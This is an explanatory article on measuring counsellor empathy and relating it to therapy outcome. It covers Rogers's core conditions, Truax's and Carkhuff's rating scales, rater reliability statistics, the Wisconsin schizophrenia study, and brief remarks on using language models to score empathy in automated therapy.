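# Counsellor empathy as a predictor of therapy outcome, from Truax and Carkhuff's studies to the evaluation of automated therapy

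## Rogers's hypothesis and how it can be tested

Counsellor empathy is a counsellor's or psychotherapist's understanding of what a client feels and means, and their success in conveying that understanding to the client. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the 1950s, largely because Carl Rogers (1902–1987), the American founder of client-centred therapy, argued that it is one of the few things a client needs from a therapist to change. In the 1960s the psychologists Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff gathered studies that scored recorded sessions for empathy. They concluded that clients of high-scoring therapists improved, while clients of low-scoring therapists stayed the same or got worse.

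Researchers now apply the same kind of scoring to automated therapy, in which software writes the counsellor's replies. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic counselling dialogues, includes a prompt with which a language model grades a counsellor's replies from 0 to 4. The top grade goes to replies that are congruent, warm, non-judgmental and accurately empathic, which are nearly the terms Rogers used in 1957. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) also uses a prompted model to rate therapists' empathy. Such a model, or a panel of human raters, may find a chatbot's reply more empathic than a counsellor's. Whether that is a reason to expect the chatbot to help depends on what the scores measure, how closely they correlate with improvement in human therapy, whether empathy causes the improvement, and whether the connection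 holds when the counsellor is a machine.

### The claim of 1957

Rogers's "The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change" set out six conditions. Bozarth, Zimring and Tausch list them in full in *Client-Centered Therapy*, a review of research from 1940 to 1999. First, the client and therapist are in psychological contact. Second, the client is in a state of incongruence, and so vulnerable or anxious. Third, the therapist is congruent, or genuine, in the relationship. Fourth, the therapist feels unconditional positive regard, a warm acceptance of every part of the client's experience. Fifth, the therapist empathically understands the client's inner frame of reference and tries to communicate this understanding. Sixth, the therapist succeeds, at least to a minimal degree, in communicating this empathy and regard to the client. The therapist's empathy, warmth and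 genuineness are called the core conditions.

Rogers defined empathy as "to sense the client's private world as if it were your own", without ever losing the "as if". A therapist who loses it is identifying with the client instead of empathising. In 1959 Rogers published a stricter definition, which required the therapist to perceive the client's frame of reference accurately, emotions included. He later loosened it again. *Empathic*, his 1975 paper, describes empathy as a process rather than a state, in which the therapist keeps checking guesses against the client's reactions. His example was a man in a group who had been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator asked whether he was angry, and he thought not. Asked whether he was dissatisfied, he thought perhaps he was. When the facilitator suggested "disappointed", he said, "That's it!" Rogers counted the exchange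 as empathic even though the first two guesses missed, because the standard was the man's own sense of what fitted. A rater who heard only the first guess would probably have marked it down.

By "necessary" Rogers meant that constructive personality change would not occur if any of the conditions was absent, and by "sufficient" that the conditions were adequate for it to occur. Taken strictly, the first claim would be refuted by a single client who changed constructively with a cold or uncomprehending therapist, and the second by a single client who had all six conditions and did not change. Hardly anyone has tested the hypothesis in that form. Researchers have instead tested a graded version, that more empathy goes with more improvement. Rogers proposed this too. In the same paper he predicted that, once all six conditions were present, the client would change more markedly the greater the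 degree of every condition except psychological contact. Either the strict claim or the graded one could still be true without the other. If a minimal degree of communicated empathy is enough, and every therapist in a study reaches it, the strict claim could be right and the study would still find no association. Conversely, a study could find a substantial association even if many clients improved without much empathy.

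Rogers also considered technique secondary. In the 1957 paper he wrote that "reflecting feelings", his school's famous practice of restating a client's emotions, was not essential to therapy and mattered only as a channel for the attitudes behind it. Caricatures of his method as repeating the client's last words so shocked him that he said almost nothing in public about empathic listening for some years. His emphasis on attitudes makes research difficult because raters can hear the technique on a recording but have to infer the attitude.

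### Truax and Carkhuff

Truax received his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin in 1960 and worked there on Rogers's large study of psychotherapy for people with schizophrenia. According to Gondra's *Las investigaciones de Carl R. Rogers sobre la esquizofrenia* (2025), Truax designed the project's scales for empathy and unconditional positive regard and directed the first round of data collection, and Rogers considered him one of the most brilliant researchers he had worked with. Carkhuff, born in 1934, received his doctorate from the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1963, according to LibraryThing's *Robert R. Carkhuff*, and later wrote a long series of manuals on helping skills.

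Truax and Carkhuff began their 1967 book, *Toward Effective Counseling and Psychotherapy*, by concluding from the evidence that therapy as practised did clients no more good on average than no treatment. The largest study they cited matched about 650 delinquency-prone boys in pairs and randomly assigned one boy from each pair to an eight-year counselling programme. The untreated boys did as well as the treated boys, or slightly better. Yet most of the treated boys said the counselling had been valuable, and the counsellors thought their relationships with the boys were highly effective. The study was an early sign that a client's or counsellor's impression of a good relationship does not prove that the client benefited.

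Other controlled studies, however, had found that certain therapists did help. Truax and Carkhuff reasoned that if the average effect is nil and some therapists help, others must do harm. This follows if the average really is nil, rather than too small for the studies to detect, and if the helpful therapists belong to the same population as the rest. They attributed the difference between helpful and harmful therapists to the core conditions. In their account, therapists who offer high levels of empathy, warmth and genuineness "produce positive changes in ...", and those who offer low levels produce deterioration or no change.

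Rogers's paper had already linked the degree of the conditions to the amount of change. Truax and Carkhuff added the claim of harm, whereas Rogers had predicted only that constructive change would not occur if a condition was missing. "Produce" is a causal verb, and a correlation between scores and improvement cannot establish causation. Truax and Carkhuff acknowledged that their survey of the literature was "to some degree selective and biased in content and viewpoint", but Truax was later less cautious. In *The Effects of Counselor Accurate Empathy and Non-Possessive Warmth*, Truax and Lister (1970) began by stating that a substantial body of research had "demonstrated the therapeutic potency" of the three conditions.

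### Whose view of the session

The first two attempts to test Rogers's hypothesis measured different things but used the same name for them. In 1958 Halkides had judges rate the core conditions from audiotape. In 1962 Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published the Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire on which clients report how their therapist seemed to them, with items such as "He understands my words but not the way I feel." Bozarth and colleagues report that both found higher levels of the conditions were associated with more successful therapy.

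*The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) later provided a theory that distinguishes these measures. It divides an empathic exchange into three phases. In the first, empathic resonance, the therapist listens closely and comes to feel and recognise what the client is experiencing. Only the therapist has direct access to this phase. In the second, expressed empathy, the therapist shows that understanding, in words or otherwise. This is the phase that an observer can hear or read. The third, received empathy, is the client's awareness of having been understood.

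Each phase can fail to lead to the next. In *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, Barrett-Lennard (1993) described a therapist who understands the client but says nothing, because the client is pressing on in distress and an interruption would hurt. In another case, the therapist says the right thing but the client mishears it. He therefore expected measures taken from different standpoints to correlate modestly at best. He thought received empathy should be most directly related to outcome, because it is the last phase before any effect on the client. Rogers's sixth condition is consistent with this, since it is met only if some of the therapist's empathy reaches the client.

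Truax and Carkhuff worked mainly from the observer's standpoint. Barrett-Lennard complained that a narrow idea of objectivity had almost entirely displaced the first and third phases in their training programme. He also held that a therapist who mirrors a client's words with a show of concern but no inner resonance is not expressing empathy. An observer with a tape or a transcript may be unable to tell such mirroring from empathy, and the problem is acute when a program has learned to write such replies.

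Researchers disagree about how closely clients, judges and therapists agree in their ratings of empathy. Rogers, relying on the Wisconsin data, wrote in 1975 that clients' perceptions matched those of unbiased judges "rather well", but that therapists were poor judges of their own empathy. Barrett-Lennard, who had more studies to draw on in 1993, found that judges' ratings on Truax's scale usually correlated only weakly with clients' ratings, and sometimes not at all. He interpreted this as slippage, but it could equally mean that one of the instruments measures something other than empathy. The low correlation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

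Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, classify the research by the same three standpoints and add a fourth kind of measure, empathic accuracy. The therapist fills in a questionnaire as they think the client would. The researcher then compares the answers with the client's own, which makes this the only one of the four measures with right answers to check against.

### Scores, change and correlation

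A process-outcome study relates what happens in therapy sessions to how the client fares. In the version that Truax and Carkhuff relied on, researchers record the sessions and cut out excerpts of a few minutes each. Trained raters score each excerpt for empathy without knowing how the case turned out, and the researchers average the scores for each client. They measure outcome separately, typically by testing the client's symptoms or functioning before and after therapy, or by asking someone to judge the improvement. Then they correlate the empathy scores with the outcomes. If clients rate empathy themselves, a questionnaire replaces the excerpts.

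The usual statistic is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear association) to +1 (the points lie exactly on a rising line). To compute it, take each client's distance from the average on both measures, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of (the sum of squared distances on the first measure times the sum of squared distances on the second). Take five imaginary clients, whose empathy scores average 3 and whose improvement averages 10 points:

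| Client | Empathy score | Improvement | Distance from average empathy | Distance from average improvement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 14 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| E | 5 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The products sum to 6. The squared distances sum to 10 for empathy and 40 for improvement, and the square root of their product, 400, is 20, so r is 6/20, or .30. Improvement tends to rise with empathy, but not consistently, as client B had the second-lowest empathy score and improved the most.

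Squaring r gives the proportion of variance explained, here .09, or 9 per cent. Predicting the average improvement of 10 points for every client gives squared errors that total 40. Predicting each client's improvement from the empathy scores, using the best-fitting line, gives a total of 36.4, which is 9 per cent less. "Explained" refers only to this reduction in squared error and does not imply cause. Elliott and colleagues pooled the published studies and found a similar r of .31, putting the variance explained at about 9 per cent.

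If empathy accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in outcome, it predicts a single client's outcome poorly, but the difference between groups of clients can still be large. Suppose that half of all clients improve, and that half have therapists who score above the midpoint on empathy. A correlation of .30 between improvement and having a high-empathy therapist would then mean that 65 per cent of clients improve in the high-empathy half and 35 per cent in the other. Few clinics would ignore that gap if they could be sure that empathy caused it.

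Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the things rated. The five empathy scores above have a variance of 2 (the squared distances from the mean add up to 10, divided by 5). If 1.5 of that comes from real differences between the sessions and 0.5 from random errors by the raters, reliability is .75. Random error shrinks a correlation towards zero by a factor equal to the square root of the reliability, so an observed .30 would correspond to about .35 with perfectly reliable ratings. Averaging over more raters reduces this error. But reliability only shows that raters are responding to the same thing, which may not be empathy. They can agree closely on a counsellor's empathy because they are all responding to a gentle voice.

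### Counting therapists as well as clients

A study of therapist empathy can include many clients and still provide little evidence if it includes few therapists. In *Therapist empathy, genuineness, and warmth and patient therapeutic outcome*, Truax (1966) studied forty patients treated by four resident psychiatrists, who saw ten patients each. If each psychiatrist was about equally empathic with all ten, the study had forty outcomes but, in effect, only four levels of empathy. The most empathic psychiatrist may also have been the most experienced, or the best at keeping patients from dropping out, and studying more patients of the same four psychiatrists could not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of empathy.

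Suppose the study had found an r of .30. With forty independent pairs of scores, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the conventional range of uncertainty around a result, would run from about −.01 to .56. With four independent pairs, it would run from −.93 to .98, which covers almost every possible correlation. The study's actual precision lies between these two cases and depends on how alike the outcomes of one therapist's clients are. When empathy varies only from therapist to therapist, the effective sample size is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of clients, m the number per therapist, and ρ (rho) the share of the variation in outcome that lies between therapists. With forty clients, ten per therapist, the effective sample size is about 28 if ρ is .05 and four if ρ is 1.

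Statisticians call this the problem of the unit of analysis, and Rogers's group at Wisconsin recognised at least part of it. According to Gondra, they had eight therapists treat three people each so that nobody could attribute the results to the skill of one or two therapists, though eight is still a small number. A chatbot is the extreme case, because one model used in ten thousand conversations is closer to one therapist than to ten thousand.

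Some studies find that a therapist's empathy varies from client to client. Where it does, researchers can also compare clients within a single caseload to test whether they do better when the same therapist understands them better, whereas comparisons between therapists bear on whom to hire or train. Comparisons within a caseload are open to the objection that some clients are easier to understand and would have recovered anyway. Rogers thought the evidence was against this objection, and that therapists offer empathy rather than clients drawing it out of them.

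## How counsellor empathy is scored

To correlate empathy with outcome, researchers have to score it, but Rogers had defined empathy as something that happens inside the therapist. Sharp (2016), in *Towards Elucidating the Operationalization and Measurement of Empathy in Clinical Outcome Research*, describes how Truax got round this difficulty by redefining empathy as a skill. Truax's "accurate empathy" combines sensitivity to the client's current feelings with "the verbal facility to communicate this understanding" in words that suit those feelings. An outside listener can score this verbal facility from a tape of the session.

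### From recording to score

Researchers score excerpts because therapy can last for months, and several people could hardly listen to every hour of it. Stoffman (1972), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Accurate Empathy and the Success of Psychotherapy*, describes some of the early samples. To compare eight hospital patients, Truax took 384 two-minute excerpts from the middle third of the therapy sessions, or about an hour and a half of talk per patient. For fourteen patients with schizophrenia, he took four minutes from every fifth interview. If those interviews lasted fifty minutes, the raters heard less than 2 per cent of the therapy. Ferdinand van der Veen chose five interviews per patient, spread from the start of therapy to its end, and took four-minute excerpts at random from their first and last thirds.

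Researchers can also define excerpts by turns in the conversation instead of by time. Langer (1972) reports in *The Implications for Construct Validity and Rogerian Theory in Three Measures* that Truax tried both methods on recordings of group therapy and found that they seemed to capture the same thing. In the guide to his scale, Truax wrote that researchers had used it on excerpts as short as two therapist statements and one client statement. He also thought that raters could work from typescripts with only a slight loss of reliability, although some of his definitions mention the therapist's tone of voice.

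The researchers then code and shuffle the excerpts so that a rater cannot tell whether one comes from early or late in therapy, or from a client who recovered. Langer drew the order of the clients from a table of random numbers, picked one of each client's five tapes at random, and went through the list five times. Raters can still hear the therapist's voice, however, and Stoffman reports Chinsky and Rappaport's 1970 objection that if a study includes only a few therapists, a rater may come to recognise one of them and give that therapist the same score every time. The ratings then look more reliable than they are, because the rater is no longer judging each excerpt separately.

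Truax often used undergraduates as raters. The five who scored the excerpts from the fourteen patients knew nothing about the clients, the therapists or the cases. Students have no school of therapy to defend, but they may miss things that an experienced clinician would hear. In Halkides's 1958 study, experienced therapists judged the recordings. When another researcher, Hart, gave the same recordings to less experienced raters, the original result disappeared. Truax and Carkhuff suggested that this happened because the scales were loosely worded and left raters to use their own judgement.

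New raters train mostly by practising and being corrected, which teaches them to score as the trainer does. Langer, the only rater on the Carkhuff scale in his own study, had two sessions with an expert whom Carkhuff had trained. They listened to three-minute excerpts and each wrote down a score. The expert then asked Langer to justify his score from Carkhuff's definitions. If the two scores differed, the expert explained his own and replayed the passage.

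The last step is to average each therapist's scores. Langer scored three excerpts from each of five interviews, so each therapist's average came from fifteen scores. The average doesn't show how much a therapist's scores vary. A therapist with fifteen scores of 3 has an average of 3, as does one with five scores of 1, five of 3 and five of 5, but a client might find the two very different.

### The nine stages of the Accurate Empathy Scale

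Truax's scale runs from stage 1, an almost complete lack of empathy, to stage 9, at which the therapist responds unerringly to everything the client feels. A rater places an excerpt mainly by judging how well the therapist responds both to the feelings the client shows plainly and to those the client only hints at. The last column gives the level on Carkhuff's later scale that Carkhuff considered nearest to each stage.

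| Stage | Feelings the client shows plainly | Feelings the client only hints at | Carkhuff level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unaware of even the most conspicuous | Unaware | 1 |
| 2 | Slightly accurate, about the most obvious only | Ignores them | 2 |
| 3 | Often accurate | Senses that they exist but does not understand them | 2 |
| 4 | Usually accurate | Recognises a few and misreads others | 3 |
| 5 | Accurate | Aware of many, somewhat inaccurate, but tentative | 3 |
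| 6 | Accurate | Recognises them but sometimes misjudges their strength | 4 |
| 7 | Accurate | Judges their strength well and points towards feelings just outside the client's awareness | 4 |
| 8 | Accurate | Names deeply hidden feelings, with small and tentative mistakes | 5 |
| 9 | Accurate | Unerring, without hesitation | 5 |

At stage 1, the therapist's replies do not fit the client's mood or what the client has said. The therapist may be bored or busy giving advice. In one of Truax's examples, a woman who has felt degraded for days asks whether a woman is supposed to accept humiliation, and the therapist casually replies, "If she asks for it." In another stage 1 example, a client says that if his trouble is only his education, he could go back and catch up. The therapist struggles through several long, halting sentences, which reveal that the therapist thought the client felt doomed.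 This therapist is trying hard but gets the same score as the callous one, because effort counts for little on this scale without accuracy.

At stage 8 the therapist is right about every feeling the client acknowledges and also puts into words meanings "of which the client is scarcely aware". Some of these guesses are wrong, but the therapist offers them tentatively and corrects the errors in mid-sentence, in a voice that matches the seriousness of the client's feelings. In Truax's example, a client is afraid of something he cannot name and mentions physical violence. The therapist suggests that being hurt by people frightens him in a way that a train crash would not. When the client hesitates, the therapist tries again, saying that a fight with people is upsetting, and the client agrees, sounding surprised. He realises that he fears losing and having everybody know it. The therapist gently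 adds that it is the idea of somebody having beaten him, of being weak.

Rogers quoted both of these stages in 1975 to illustrate the scale. His own description of empathy was more cautious than stage 8. He too wanted therapists to sense meanings the client was scarcely aware of, but he warned them against trying to uncover feelings the client was totally unaware of, since that would be too threatening. The upper stages therefore reward something close to interpretation, and a therapist who deliberately stayed within Rogers's limit might score lower.

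The definitions are also hard to apply. Several differ mainly in words of frequency, such as "often" at stage 3 and "usually" at stage 4, and an excerpt with two therapist remarks is too short to show the difference. From stage 3 upwards, the rater must also decide what the client feels but has not said. Nobody has asked the client, so if the therapist and the rater make the same wrong guess, the therapist gets a high score.

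### Carkhuff's five levels

Carkhuff reduced the nine stages to five levels to make the scale less ambiguous and more reliable. He also wrote the scale for any helpful conversation, so it refers to a "first person" and a "second person" instead of a therapist and a client. The main change is that the rater judges whether the reply takes away from, matches or adds to what the client has just expressed.

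- Level 1: the reply ignores what the client expressed or detracts from it significantly.
- Level 2: the reply responds to the client's expressed feelings but loses a noticeable part of the emotion or distorts the meaning.
- Level 3: the reply is "essentially interchangeable" with what the client said, because it expresses the same feeling and the same meaning.
- Level 4: the reply adds noticeably, by expressing a feeling deeper than the client was able to express.
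- Level 5: the reply adds significantly to both feeling and meaning. If the client is already exploring something deep, it is enough for the helper to be fully with them.

A simple test of interchangeability is to put the reply in the first person and ask whether the client could have said it instead without changing what they were telling the counsellor. Carkhuff considered level 3 the minimum for a helpful conversation.

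This invented example applies these definitions. A client who looks after her elderly mother says, with some anger: "My brother phones her once a month and she tells everyone how good he is. I'm there every day. I do the shopping, the tablets, all of it. I shouldn't mind, should I?"

| Level | Reply | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Have you asked the council about a paid carer?" | Gives practical advice and ignores her resentment completely. |
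| 2 | "That sounds like a lot to fit into a day." | Responds to her workload, but her complaint was about who gets the credit. Most of the anger has gone. |
| 3 | "You do the work and he gets the praise. It annoys you, and you feel it shouldn't." | Keeps the annoyance and the doubt about whether she is entitled to it, and adds nothing. |
| 4 | "It annoys you, and maybe it hurts as well, as if she doesn't notice what you do." | Adds hurt, which she has not mentioned but which fits what she said. |
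| 5 | "It hurts to hear her praise him. Perhaps you keep hoping she'll say it about you one day, and you're a little ashamed of still wanting that." | Adds the hurt, a wish behind it and her shame at the wish, and so explains why she asks whether she should mind. |

The top two scores depend on the counsellor's guesses being right. If the client answered, "No, I'm just sick of him getting away with it," the last two replies would describe the counsellor's idea of her feelings instead of what she actually felt, and they would score level 2 under Carkhuff's definitions. A rater whose excerpt ends before she answers has to decide whether hurt is plausible. Many people would think it is, which favours a counsellor who says what most people would expect a neglected daughter to feel. If she had sounded exhausted instead of angry on the recording, the remark about fitting a lot into a day might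 have earned a 3.

Even practising therapists can score low. The 24 therapists in Langer's study worked at a university counselling centre, and about half were senior staff with doctorates. Their average scores ranged from 1.20 to 3.17, with a mean of 2.15, and only two therapists reached the level that Carkhuff considered the minimum. The scores alone cannot show whether most of these therapists were failing their clients or the rater was severe.

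### Raters who agree and raters who rank alike

Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, distinguished agreement between raters from reliability. Raters agree if they give the same counsellor the same score, and they are reliable if their scores rise and fall together across counsellors, even if one rater scores lower overall. A rater who gives every counsellor two points less than another rater does may therefore still be useful, because both put the counsellors in the same order even though they never give the same score.

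To show the difference, Tinsley and Weiss invented three sets of scores. In each set, three judges rate ten counsellors on the Accurate Empathy Scale.

| | Identical scores | Same ranking, different levels | Similar scores, no shared ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scores from each judge | 1–9, 1–9, 1–9 | 1–5, 3–7, 5–9 | 4–5, 4–5, 3–5 |
| Average score from each judge | 4.8, 4.8, 4.8 | 3.0, 5.0, 7.0 | 4.7, 4.4, 4.1 |
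| Counsellors with the same score from all three judges | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Counsellors whose three scores lie within one point | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Intraclass correlation, ignoring differences in level | 1.00 | 1.00 | −.01 |
| Intraclass correlation, counting differences in level as error | 1.00 | .18 | −.10 |

The usual measure of inter-rater reliability is the intraclass correlation, (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W), where k is the number of judges. B is k times the variance of the counsellors' average scores, and W is the average variance among the scores that each counsellor receives. In the set where the judges rank the counsellors identically but score at different levels, the first counsellor gets a 1, a 3 and a 5, and the last gets a 5, a 7 and a 9. Each counsellor's three scores have a variance of 4, so W is 4. The counsellors' averages run from 3 to 7 with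 a variance of 2.22, so B is 6.67. The correlation is (6.67 − 4) / (6.67 + 2 × 4), or .18. If the researcher first subtracts each judge's average from that judge's scores, the three judges' scores match perfectly, W falls to zero and the correlation is 1.

The figure a researcher needs depends on how they will use the scores. If the same raters score every therapist, the raters only need to rank them alike for the researcher to correlate empathy with outcome. If different raters score different therapists, a severe rater lowers some therapists' scores regardless of their empathy, so the researcher has to count differences in severity as error. Raters must also agree on the actual scores to support any claim about them, such as that 22 of Langer's 24 therapists fell below the minimum. A more lenient rater could have ranked those therapists the same way and overturned that claim.

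In the set with similar scores and no shared ranking, the judges nearly agree on every counsellor, but their reliability is about zero because the counsellors hardly differ and the small differences are mostly noise. Tinsley and Weiss noted that a narrow range of scores was common in counselling research. They recommended having the same judges rate a more varied group, to find out whether the counsellors really were alike or the judges were using the scale badly.

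Tinsley and Weiss also criticised how researchers reported these figures. Almost no published study that used rating scales reported the agreement between raters, and some gave a reliability figure from other investigators' research. Carkhuff had sometimes asked raters to score the same material twice and reported how well each rater's two sets of scores matched. Tinsley and Weiss pointed out that three raters could disagree completely and still do well on this test, as long as each was consistent.

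A reliability figure may refer to one rater or to the average of several, and the figure for the average is always higher if the raters' scores are positively correlated. The Spearman-Brown formula converts one to the other. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Four raters with individual reliabilities of .50 have a combined reliability of .80. The combined figure is the right one if the study uses the raters' average score, but it overstates the reliability of any single rater.

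After training, Langer's scores correlated .74 with the expert's over nineteen excerpts. At the end of the study he scored some of those practice excerpts again, and the correlation was .95. But his averages for the 24 clients correlated only .51 with scores that a rater in an earlier study had given to many of the same interviews. The first two figures come from material he had practised on or already heard, so the third is probably a better guide to how closely two trained people agree when they score the same therapists separately. Langer called the reliability of his ratings low.

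### Questionnaires for clients and therapists

The Relationship Inventory needs no trained raters because the client does the rating. In the form Langer used, its empathy subscale has sixteen statements, eight favourable to the therapist and eight unfavourable. The favourable ones include "He nearly always knows exactly what I mean" and "He appreciates what my experiences feel like to me." The unfavourable ones include "He responds to me mechanically" and "He tries to understand me from his own point of view." The client marks each statement from +3 (strongly true) to −3 (strongly untrue), with no neutral option. The score is the sum of the favourable answers minus the sum of the unfavourable ones, and ranges from −48 to +48. If a client's favourable answers add up to 9 and the unfavourable ones to −14, the therapist scores 23.

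Some of the statements describe things that a client can only infer from how the therapist behaves. One is that the therapist can take in the client's worst pain without being weighed down by it, which is a questionnaire version of Rogers's "as if" condition.

Each client rates their own therapist, so there is usually no second rater to compare. Barrett-Lennard instead divided the items into two halves and compared clients' scores on them, which gave a split-half reliability coefficient of .86 for 42 clients. He did not report how stable clients' answers were over time, because he expected the relationship itself to change from session to session. When 45 college students described their friendships twice, the coefficient for the stability of their answers was .89.

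The inventory also exists in forms for therapists and for observers. A therapist marks statements such as "I try to see things through his eyes." For his observer version, Langer changed "my eyes" to "the client's eyes" and gave the form to a trained judge. Three minutes of recording was too little to answer sixteen questions about a therapist, so the judge heard ten minutes from each interview. The ratings of two judges who had discussed them during training correlated at .99, which Langer considered inflated. In a later check on a sample of the study's own tapes, the correlation was .63.

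Researchers still use the inventory. *Exploring the Question: "Does Empathy Work in the Same Way in Online and In-Person Therapeutic Settings?"* used an Italian version, with a forty-item form for the client and another for the therapist, both completed after every session. Therapists estimated how much empathy they had conveyed, so the researchers could compare their view of each session with the client's.

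A shorter questionnaire by David Burns has ten items, which the client scores from 0 to 3. Subtracting the scores on the five negative items from those on the five positive ones gives a total between −15 and +15. *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training* used a French translation in role plays, with one form for the helper and another for the person being helped. Internal consistency, the degree to which answers to different items correlate, was .83 to .84 for the people being helped but only .58 to .66 for the helpers.

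Stewart Mercer and colleagues developed the CARE measure (Consultation and Relational Empathy) in Scotland for patients to fill in after seeing a general practitioner. Patients rate the doctor from poor to excellent on ten items, which include really listening, fully understanding their concerns, explaining things clearly and making a plan with them. A doctor can therefore earn a good score partly through explaining and planning well, which Rogers did not count as empathy.

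An even shorter instrument is the *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)*, a single question intended for patients, practitioners, students and observers. Its developers wanted it to combine six components of therapeutic empathy, and tested the patient version first. One question is quick to answer, but the answer doesn't show which component the patient had in mind.

Tests of empathic accuracy, such as the one by Cartwright and Lerner that Langer describes, measure the gap between clients' descriptions of themselves and their therapists' predictions of those descriptions. Other researchers present every therapist with the same situation and score the responses, as in the later facilitative interpersonal skills task, so that no therapist benefits from having an easy client. The choice of method matters, because Kurtz tried six measures of empathy on the same counsellors and found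 that the measures were unrelated.

### Ratings of whole sessions

Many observers now rate whole sessions instead of excerpts. The nine items of the Therapist Empathy Scale, each scored from 1 to 7, cover the therapist's understanding, feeling, attitude and attunement to the client. Its developers tested it on 315 sessions by 91 therapists. *Formality in psychotherapy* used it to rate 39 videotaped counselling sessions in Cantonese, with eight raters who had trained on eight other recordings. Therapists score higher on one item, expressiveness, if they speak with energy and vary their pitch to suit the client's mood. Truax had treated tone as one of several signs of understanding rather than as a separate item. A written reply has no pitch, so raters can't apply the expressiveness item to text without changing it.

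The nine items in the Cantonese study had an internal consistency of .96, which is high enough to suggest that the raters formed one overall impression of each therapist and scored every item from it. Internal consistency does not measure whether two raters would form the same impression.

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) includes a global rating for empathy, which is explicitly based on the rater's overall impression. Supervisors and researchers use the MITI to check whether a counsellor is practising motivational interviewing properly. This style of counselling, common in the treatment of drug and alcohol problems, helps clients find their own reasons to change. *Rate My Therapist*, a study of automated empathy scoring, used human ratings of 200 sessions on a seven-point version of the empathy scale. A low score meant the counsellor had shown no interest in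 the client's perspective, and a high score meant "a deep understanding" of it.

The intraclass correlation between raters was .60. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was .74. The high sessions averaged 5.90 and the low ones 2.16, so telling them apart is easier than deciding whether a counsellor deserves a 4 or a 5. Software that learns to separate high from low has therefore learned the easier task.

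Some studies still use untrained raters. In *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, two university students watched short segments of five therapists' sessions in random order and scored each from 1 to 9 on first impressions. The reliability of their averaged scores was .58, which by the Spearman-Brown formula means about .41 for one student. The researchers explained empathy to them as the therapist "as it were" taking part in the client's emotions. Truax had specifically excluded this in his guide, writing that it would be undesirable for a therapist to feel the same emotions as the client. Two studies can therefore define empathy in nearly opposite ways even when both use the same kind of raters, short excerpts and a nine-point scale.

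The following table contains different kinds of reliability figures. Only those marked "between raters" measure how closely two people agree when they score the same therapist.

| Instrument | Who judges | What they judge | Scale | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Empathy Scale | Trained raters, often students | Excerpts, usually of two to four minutes | Nine stages | About .7 between raters |
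| Carkhuff scale | Trained raters | Three-minute excerpts | Five levels | .74 between raters after training, .51 across two studies |
| First-impression rating | Untrained students | Short video segments | 1 to 9 | .58 between raters, for the average of two |
| Relationship Inventory, client form | Client | The relationship so far | Sixteen items, −3 to +3 | .86 between halves of the questionnaire |
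| Relationship Inventory, observer form | Trained rater | Ten-minute excerpts | Sixteen items, −3 to +3 | .63 between raters |
| Burns's Empathy Scale | Client or helper | The session just finished | Ten items, 0 to 3 | Internal consistency .83–.84 (clients), .58–.66 (helpers) |
| CARE | Patient | The consultation just finished | Ten items, poor to excellent | Internal consistency above .90 |
| Therapist Empathy Scale | Trained raters | A whole session on video | Nine items, 1 to 7 | Internal consistency .96 |
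| MITI empathy rating | Trained raters | A recorded session | One rating, 1 to 7 | .60 between raters, or kappa .74 for high against low |

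## The outcome studies behind Truax and Carkhuff's claim

The claim that therapists can harm clients as well as help them grew out of a project that Rogers led at the University of Wisconsin. He moved there in 1957 to test whether his therapy, which he had used with troubled students, would also help people hospitalised with schizophrenia. He published the results with Eugene Gendlin, Donald Kiesler and Truax in *The Therapeutic Relationship and Its Impact* (1967), the same year Truax and Carkhuff published their own book.

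### The Wisconsin project

According to Gondra, the team chose 32 patients at Mendota State Hospital: 16 chronic cases who had been admitted several times and 16 who had been in hospital for no more than eight months. They added 16 healthy volunteers. They divided each of the three groups into two sets of eight, matched for age, sex, social and educational background and severity of disturbance, and tossed a coin to decide which set would have psychotherapy. The remaining patients had the hospital's usual programme, which included group therapy and occupational therapy, so the study compared Rogers's therapy with other care rather than with no treatment. Everyone took a battery of tests every three months.

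On average, the patients who had psychotherapy did no better than the patients who did not. But Eckert (1986), in *Client-Perceived Therapist Positive Regard and Psychotherapy Outcome*, points out that outcomes within the treated group varied with the level of the core conditions. Stoffman reports that all eight patients whose therapists offered low conditions fell below the median for change in psychological functioning, while six of the eight whose therapists offered high conditions changed for the better. Half of the 16 control patients were above the median and half were below.

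The low group's results are the main evidence for harm. Eight of the 24 patients in the control and low groups were above the median, and all eight were controls. If those eight had been distributed at random among the 24, the chance of none being in the low group would have been a little under 2 per cent. Truax and Wargo (1966) put the conclusion in the subtitle of *Psychotherapeutic Encounters that Change Behavior: For Better or For Worse*.

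The results for time spent out of hospital were different. The high group spent significantly more time out of hospital than either the low group or the controls, but the low group did no better or worse than the controls. Truax later checked hospital records for the nine years before therapy and the nine years after it began. The groups had not differed before therapy. Afterwards, the high group showed a stronger trend towards leaving hospital than the low group or the controls, while patients from the low group tended to stay in hospital or return to it.

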